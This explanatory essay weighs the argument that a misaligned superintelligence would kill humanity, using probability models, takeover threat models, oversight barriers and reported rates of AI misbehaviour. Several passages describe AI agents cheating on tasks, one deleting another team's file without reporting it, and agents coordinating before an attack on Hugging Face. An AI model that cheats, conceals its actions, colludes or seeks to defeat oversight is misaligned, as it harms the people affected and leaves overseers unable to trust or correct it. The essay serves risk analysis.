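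A commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI that cares slightly about humanity might not give up even a little for it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a living humanity to an empty Earth but still prefer one more galaxy to both. Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI is willing to give up a tiny share of what it has. He adds that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. People do often care in this way, but nobody knows whether training would make a superintelligence care this way too.

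In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares writes that deliberately making an AI care about people a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He and Yudkowsky add that most ways of caring a little would turn out badly. An AI might alter people to suit its other preferences, hold them forever to the moral views of the 2020s, or decide that nematodes count as people and build a paradise for them instead.

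Many of those futures would be horrible, but people would survive in several of them, so this part of the reply is a stronger argument against expecting a good future than against expecting survival. Competition threatens survival more directly. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly kind to humans* includes the argument that rivalry among AIs would wear away very small amounts of concern for humans.

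If Greenblatt is right, an AI misaligned enough to take over could still be aligned well enough to spare people. Preventing extinction would then require much less alignment than preventing takeover. But people who survived a takeover would not get a second chance, because they would have permanently lost control.

### Why near-certain success demands near-perfect behaviour

A simple formula connects the standard for alignment with the success premise. Suppose AIs have *N* occasions on which they could attack. On each occasion the chance of an attempt is *e*, and the chance that an attempt succeeds is *s*. The chance of disaster on any one occasion is *es*, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *es*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The total risk is

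P = 1 − (1 − es)^N

Suppose AIs have a million occasions to try to kill humanity, with a one-in-a-million chance of an attempt on each. If every attempt succeeds, the total risk is about 63%. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the risk is about 1%, even though the AIs are no better aligned.

The formula also gives the standard AIs would have to meet. When the acceptable risk is small, the largest tolerable *e* is roughly that risk divided by *Ns*.

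| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Total risk if *e* is one in a million | Largest *e* that keeps total risk to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

The demand for near-perfect behaviour therefore comes mainly from the assumption that attempts nearly always succeed. For comparison, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker point out that thousands of years of laws, education and religion have failed to make humans safe. People murder several hundred thousand others every year, so *e* is far from zero for humans, but humanity survives because no murderer has had a realistic chance of killing everyone.

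The number of occasions matters too. If *N* were a billion instead of a million, even a 1% chance of success would make disaster almost certain at the same *e*. It's not obvious what should count as an occasion. A chatbot may have billions of conversations in which an attack would be hopeless. A superintelligence running the world's factories might make a single decision that determined whether humanity survived.

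The two chances are also related, because a cautious AI attacks only when it is likely to succeed. Stronger defences could therefore lower *e* as well as *s*. For the same reason, *e* might rise as AIs become more powerful, even if their goals stay the same. A million harmless occasions with a weak AI would then be poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

### When copies fail together

The formula treats each occasion as independent, but copies of one model have the same parameters and therefore the same flaws. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training has given a model a flaw that makes it attack on one occasion in a thousand, and a 99% chance that it will never attack. Its average *e* is one in 100,000. Over a million occasions, if every attack succeeds, the formula gives a risk above 99.99%. The true risk is 1%, because there is a 99% chance that no copy ever attacks.

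Shared flaws can also make safeguards less useful. If safeguards reduced each attempt's chance of success to 1%, the formula's answer would fall to about 10%, but the true risk would stay at nearly 1%, because a flawed model would make about a thousand attempts and about ten would succeed. Withdrawing every copy after the first failed attempt would help much more, reducing the risk to 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000.

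That works only if the attempts come one at a time. If thousands of copies attacked together, people might have no chance to respond to the first failure, and the joint attack could be far more likely to succeed than an attack by one copy. Copies can already work together to do harm. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before their July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

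Safeguards may also share flaws. Three safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a thousand if their failures were independent, but one in ten if the same attacks defeated all three. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects a rapid gain in capability to break many of the assumptions behind alignment at about the same time. He compares this with human history, in which people's desires served reproduction fairly well for a very long time before contraception and other technologies arrived in a quick burst.

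### What current misbehaviour rates measure

Developers and outside testers now publish figures for how often AIs misbehave, but these may not be suitable values for *e*. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

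Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives a figure of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and describes what counts as cheating. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in July. It ran five models from OpenAI and Anthropic through cybersecurity exercises with clear rules, 475 times each. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs.

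Deleting another team's file is far less extreme than trying to take over the world, so these percentages could be much higher than the chance of a hostile attempt. Testers also choose situations that encourage cheating, and such situations may be rare in ordinary use. The rates vary a lot between tests. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), but never tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in the simulations that UK AISI ran after its July incident.

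Cheating is still relevant evidence. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such behaviour signals worse trouble when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks is therefore somewhat reassuring, but an AI that was waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave could also have a low rate.

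If a takeover attempt would almost certainly succeed, even rare attempts matter, and a few hundred test runs cannot rule them out. If testers ran a model 475 times and saw no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in a million, they would need about three million runs without an attempt, and the AI would have to behave in those runs as it would if it had a real chance of succeeding.

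## Testing the argument as a chain of premises

An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. A valid argument can still have false premises, so someone can call the argument about superintelligence valid and still expect humanity to survive.

Most of the argument passes this test easily. If the first superintelligence that anyone runs isn't aligned well enough, it will try to kill everyone. If it tries, it will succeed. If it succeeds, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. It follows that if its alignment isn't good enough, everyone will die and nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

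The full conclusion, that alignment must be good enough before anyone runs the first superintelligence, also assumes that people want to survive, which hardly anyone disputes, and that nobody could fix a badly aligned superintelligence once it was running. But such an AI might run for a year before it attacked, and if its makers noticed the fault in that year, they could retrain it. To rule this out, proponents have to add the premise that the AI would attack, hide its goals or resist retraining before anyone could repair it. Someone could doubt this premise while accepting the other three.

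### Terms that change their meaning

A valid argument stops being valid if one of its terms changes meaning partway through. Here, the easiest term to get wrong is "superintelligence". People sometimes defend the success premise by saying that an AI which lost to humanity would not have been a superintelligence. This makes the premise true by definition, but it leaves open whether anyone will build such an AI.

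Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone will build an AI that surpasses people at every mental task that matters, and a 50% chance that such an AI would defeat humanity. If "superintelligence" means any AI that surpasses people in this way, the chance that someone builds one is 80% and its chance of winning is 50%. If the word means only an AI that would win, its chance of winning is 100% by definition, but the chance that someone builds one is only 40%. Under both definitions, the chance that people build an AI able to defeat them is 40%. An argument that combines the 80% from the first definition with the 100% from the second wrongly doubles that chance to 80%.

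Changing the definition can also change which AI the conclusion is about. The first AI that surpasses people at everything might appear years before the first one that would be sure to succeed if it tried to kill humanity. If so, its makers could learn from the earlier AI's failures.

"Try" can mean anything from wanting people out of the way to running a long, well-planned campaign against them. The success premise is most plausible for a full campaign. But the usual argument for the motive premise, that power is useful for almost any goal, mainly supports the claim that an AI would want more power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of arguments for catastrophic risk, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives separate reasons for thinking that AIs might seek power, that they might obtain it, and that their having it could lead to catastrophe.

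In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc, a researcher at Arb Research, gives the example of a father who needs some money and influence to look after his children, but for whom more power isn't always better. To get from an AI wanting power to it destroying humanity, proponents need the much stronger claim that, for a wide range of goals, an AI's best option overall would be to pursue power even if this destroyed humanity. Svarc finds that much less plausible than the claim that power is useful. The gap between the two claims is smaller for an AI that could take over while giving up almost nothing else it valued.

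The meaning of "good enough" can shift in the same way. On the easy reading of the motive premise, the phrase means only that the AI doesn't try to kill everyone. Someone who accepts the premise on that reading and then concludes that alignment must be perfect has changed the phrase's meaning.

### Certain success and unlikely attempts

The success premise can be completely true even if an attempt is very unlikely.

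An airline pilot who tries to crash a plane will usually succeed. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people aboard. People still fly, because hardly any pilots try this. The same distinction applies to AI. If *b* is the chance that someone builds a superintelligence, *t* the chance that it then tries to kill everyone, and *s* the chance that the attempt succeeds, the risk is

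P = b × t × s

If *b* and *s* are both 1, the risk equals *t*, which could still be anywhere from 0 to 1. To show that the danger is large, proponents therefore need the motive premise and evidence that alignment will fail.

In a valid argument, the conclusion's chance of being false is at most the sum of the premises' chances of being false. Someone who is 90% confident in each of the success, motive and one-try premises should be at least 70% confident that a badly aligned first superintelligence would cause a disaster nobody could correct. At 60% confidence in each, the rule sets no minimum, because the three 40% chances of being false add up to 120%.

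This rule works however the premises are related, but it gives only a minimum. To get an actual estimate, people usually take the chance that the first premise is true and multiply it by the chance that each later premise is true if all the earlier ones are.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this method to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith loosely defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, so it need not kill everyone. He considers AIs that can make and carry out plans, understand what they would gain from power, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion.

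| Premise (by 2070) | Chance if the earlier premises are true | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AIs at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
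| Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the individual figures unchanged. Raising only the first two to 100% would bring the overall estimate to 9.9%, the product of the other four. AI has advanced so much since 2021 that someone might now be certain of those first two premises.

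His premise about the difficulty of alignment doesn't require perfection. He expects complete alignment to be very difficult, but an AI meets his practical standard if it doesn't seek power in unintended ways in the situations it will actually face. People can influence those situations by limiting what the AI can do and monitoring it. This is partly why he gives the premise a probability of only 40%.

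The premise that power-seeking would grow until it disempowered nearly everyone is the closest of the six to the success premise. Carlsmith gives it 40%, while Yudkowsky is almost certain that a superintelligence would win, but they are considering different situations. Carlsmith's AIs may surpass people at only some tasks, and they face a world that has just suffered about six times the damage of Hurricane Katrina and may respond forcefully. Someone could agree with his 40% and still think that a far more capable AI would be almost sure to win.

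Carlsmith warns against relying heavily on the result. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also expects the method to miss some risk, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, scientists might build a dangerous AI out of curiosity, without strong incentives to do so.

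To check whether the number of steps had affected his answer, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking about the original six premises.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, grouped the steps into four links: capable AIs, misalignment, power-seeking and permanent human disempowerment. She examined misalignment and power-seeking, and found the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". She found strong evidence that AIs exploit badly specified goals. For example, an AI playing a boat-racing game drove in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. She found few examples of AIs learning the wrong goal from correct feedback, and the case for power-seeking relied mostly on theory.

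### Four barriers, any one of which would be enough

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne approach the question from the opposite direction. In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), which first appeared in the journal *Philosophy of AI* in 2025, they ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They describe four barriers:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
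- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AIs that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four barriers fail: the technical plateau, the cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. Cappelen and colleagues multiply together each barrier's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each chance is 50%, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If each is 90%, it is about 66%.

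They also work out the result for several imaginary people with different views:

| View | Technical plateau holds | Ban holds | Alignment holds | Oversight holds | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Hopeful about alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Hopeful about a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
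| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist assigns each barrier a probability of failure nine times as high as the strong optimist does, but the pessimist's probability that all four fail is 6,561 times as high. Modest disagreements about individual barriers can therefore produce an enormous disagreement about whether all of them will fail.

The three philosophers think the strong optimist is too confident and that the risk of AI destroying humanity in the next few thousand years is at least 5%. Someone who gave the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity would still have to give alignment or oversight at least a 75% chance of working to keep the total risk to 5%. By "destroying" they mean causing extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AIs hold political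 power but leave people largely free in their personal lives.

If a superintelligence that tried to destroy humanity would always succeed, the oversight barrier in their model would have no chance of working. When each barrier starts with an even chance of working, this would double the risk from 6.25% to 12.5%. In the pessimist's case, the risk would rise only from 66% to 73%. The other three barriers would still determine most of the result in both cases.

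### What the critics replied

*Philosophy of AI* published several commentaries on the paper, and the three philosophers published their replies on 25 December 2025. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, liked the new perspective. Vredenburgh observes that debates about AI usually start by assuming that humanity will survive and ask what could destroy it, whereas Cappelen and colleagues start from its destruction and ask what could prevent that. People who dismiss AI risk then have to explain how humanity would survive, rather than just find fault with the other side's scenarios.

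Leonard Dung, who co-wrote *Misalignment or misuse?*, points out that a list of ways to survive is probably incomplete, so a risk estimate based on it may be too high. His example of a missing entry is a world in which many misaligned superintelligences, none under human control, prevent each other from taking over. Premises leading to a catastrophe, like Carlsmith's, describe only some of the ways it could happen, so an estimate based on them may be too low. Dung suggests using the first estimate as an upper bound and the second as a lower bound.

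In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are willing to add this as a fifth survival story. They accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness or a better invitation. The list might be incomplete, but it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason nobody had thought of. The comparison is less convincing for superintelligence, because people know from experience why friends miss parties and have no such experience with superintelligence.

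The bounds also work only if the individual probabilities are reasonable. Carlsmith's revised estimate, above 10%, is higher than the moderate optimist's 6.25%, so a lower bound would exceed an upper bound. Dung would treat this as a sign that at least one estimate was wrong. Different definitions might explain part of the conflict, because Carlsmith counts some losses of control that Cappelen and colleagues leave out.

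Svarc objects to the paper's case against alignment, arguing that nations also favour some people over others and come into conflict, but few people would conclude from this alone that nations will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nations deter each other because they are similar enough in strength to do real damage, whereas people might be unable to deter a much stronger AI. They also say they meant only to show that nobody should be as sure of alignment's success as the strong optimist is, not to prove that alignment would fail.

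Their point about deterrence also connects the success and motive premises, since an AI that was almost sure to win would have less reason to hold back.

Marco Grossi thinks the barriers are even more closely connected. People may need trustworthy AIs to supervise other AIs, so if alignment fails, many methods of oversight fail too. In Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025), half of the oversight methods rely on aligned AI. Oversight's chance of working therefore falls from 50% to 25% once alignment has failed, which raises the total risk from 6.25% to about 9.4%. If a third of the methods rely on alignment and another third on a successful ban, the total risk is about 10.4%.

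Cappelen and colleagues' formula already allows for this, because it uses the probability that oversight fails given that everything else has failed. Grossi objects to setting that probability at 50% merely for lack of better information. Grossi is also sceptical about allowing for survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding one with a 50% chance of success would halve the 6.25%, and adding four would reduce it to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many to add, so Grossi doubts that anyone can give a sensible number, or even a range, for the overall probability.

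### How multiplying can mislead

The formula for multiplying these probabilities is correct. Errors come from the numbers people put into it and the steps they choose to include. The most common mistake is to estimate each step's probability as though it were independent of the earlier steps.

Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In one, alignment is easy and governments are careful, so each of the four barriers fails only 10% of the time. In the other, each fails 90% of the time. The chance that all four fail is 0.01% in the first world and 65.6% in the second, so the overall risk is about 33%. Each barrier fails half the time on average, and multiplying those averages would give only 6.25%. That figure is too low because if the first barrier fails, it is a strong sign that people are in the dangerous world, which raises the chance that the second will fail from 50% to 82%.

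Barriers can also affect each other in less obvious ways. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody bans more powerful AIs, and one of them destroys humanity in 2040. Grossi describes the reverse problem. People try to stop AI research, but AIs keep improving themselves, though more slowly. When a powerful one appears, people's methods of oversight are out of date.

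Yudkowsky has criticised multi-step estimates since at least 2016. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance less than 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave Trump a 74% chance of winning the nomination.

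Yudkowsky identifies three problems with such estimates. People forget to estimate each later stage on the assumption that the earlier ones happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer moderate probabilities to extreme ones, so adding more stages makes almost anything look unlikely. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% will get at most 33% after five steps and 11% after ten. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, market odds on Trump in late March were roughly equivalent to an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Without the market, these figures might have sounded overconfident.

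Yudkowsky writes that he has "never used this style of reasoning" and advises others not to use it. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) questions whether it is a fallacy. Some events do require many steps, and Carlsmith, who discusses the same problems, adds that guessing the final answer directly can hide how many things have to go wrong.

How someone frames the question can affect their answer as much as the evidence does. Suppose a person assigns a probability of 80% to every plausible claim. If they consider six claims that must all be true for humanity to die, they will put the risk at 26%. If they instead consider six that must all be true for humanity to survive, they will put the chance of survival at 26% and the risk at 74%. Someone who gets such different answers has a good reason to revise some of the individual estimates.

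People who expect disaster can make the opposite mistake by treating each step as almost certain and never counting the steps. Someone who is 97% sure of each of ten claims may feel sure of the whole argument, but multiplying the ten gives only 74%. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. If that outcome depended on five steps, each would need a probability of about 99.9% on average. Kraus considers the figure premature because nobody knows how hard alignment will be, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking power, or how the world will change before one appears.

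Yudkowsky could reply that disaster doesn't depend on a single chain, because it could happen in many ways. That can justify a high estimate, but *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns that adding routes can make anything look likely, just as adding steps can make anything look unlikely. If someone lists five independent routes to disaster and gives each a 20% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 67%. If the true figure for each is 5%, the chance is only 23%.

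### A critic's estimate

One critic of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* multiplied the probabilities of five steps to estimate a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone. The critic gave a 90% chance that people would build superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training would leave them catastrophically misaligned, a 30% chance that better methods would then fail too, a 40% chance that people would not shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that the AI could defeat humanity.

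A reply accused the critic of the multiple-stage fallacy. The critic had said that each estimate assumed the previous safeguards had failed, so the method was correct, but the numbers are easier to question. If ordinary training failed to align an AI, that would suggest alignment was harder than the critic had expected, which would make better methods more likely to fail too. Raising the chance that those methods would fail from 30% to 60%, and the chance that people would not shut the AI down from 40% to 70%, would increase the overall probability to 9%.

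Someone certain of all five steps would put the risk at 100%, about 39 times the critic's estimate of 2.6%. The two alignment steps account for a factor of 11, the response to near misses for 2.5, and the success premise for only 1.25. If the critic became certain that a superintelligence would win, the estimate would rise only to 3.2%. The critic still considers a risk of one in forty terrible and wants the world to do much more to reduce it.

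### Which links divide people

*Why They Disagree* examines such disagreements on a larger scale. It uses language models to extract the reasoning in Lex Fridman Podcast interviews released between April 2018 and March 2026, and to sort each speaker's premises into five types: facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, values and definitions. It then compares optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, including arguments by people who had never debated each other.

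Of the 9,182 such pairs, 82% had conclusions that contradicted each other. The models then searched for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all their other disagreements.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises in the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
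| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the remaining 4%, approximately. Speakers talked most about current facts but disagreed about them relatively rarely. Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about what AI will do or what would cause what.

The study, for example, compares Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people exaggerate the danger. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do at present. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many well-behaved AIs could make a catastrophic failure recoverable. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation by hostile AIs, much as a filter blocks spam. He also expects countermeasures to follow new dangers, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that pattern won't help if a disaster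 leaves nobody to develop a countermeasure.

These disagreements are about the success and one-try premises, but other common arguments in the interviews are about different premises. Twelve pessimists argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for humans. Ten optimists answered that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, and some said that AI lacks the drives that evolution gave to animals. Neither answer is a reason to think a superintelligence would fail if it tried to kill humanity.

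Across the interviews, 76% of the conclusions relied on at least one unspoken premise, and speakers left about 40% of their definitions unspoken. Two people could therefore use "superintelligence" or "control" in different senses without noticing. The language models' reconstructions of these missing premises and definitions may sometimes be wrong. Human coders checked the extracted arguments for only thirty speakers, and podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. However, in a separate project, opposing experts who discussed AI risk for months also differed mainly over forecasts and causes rather than values.
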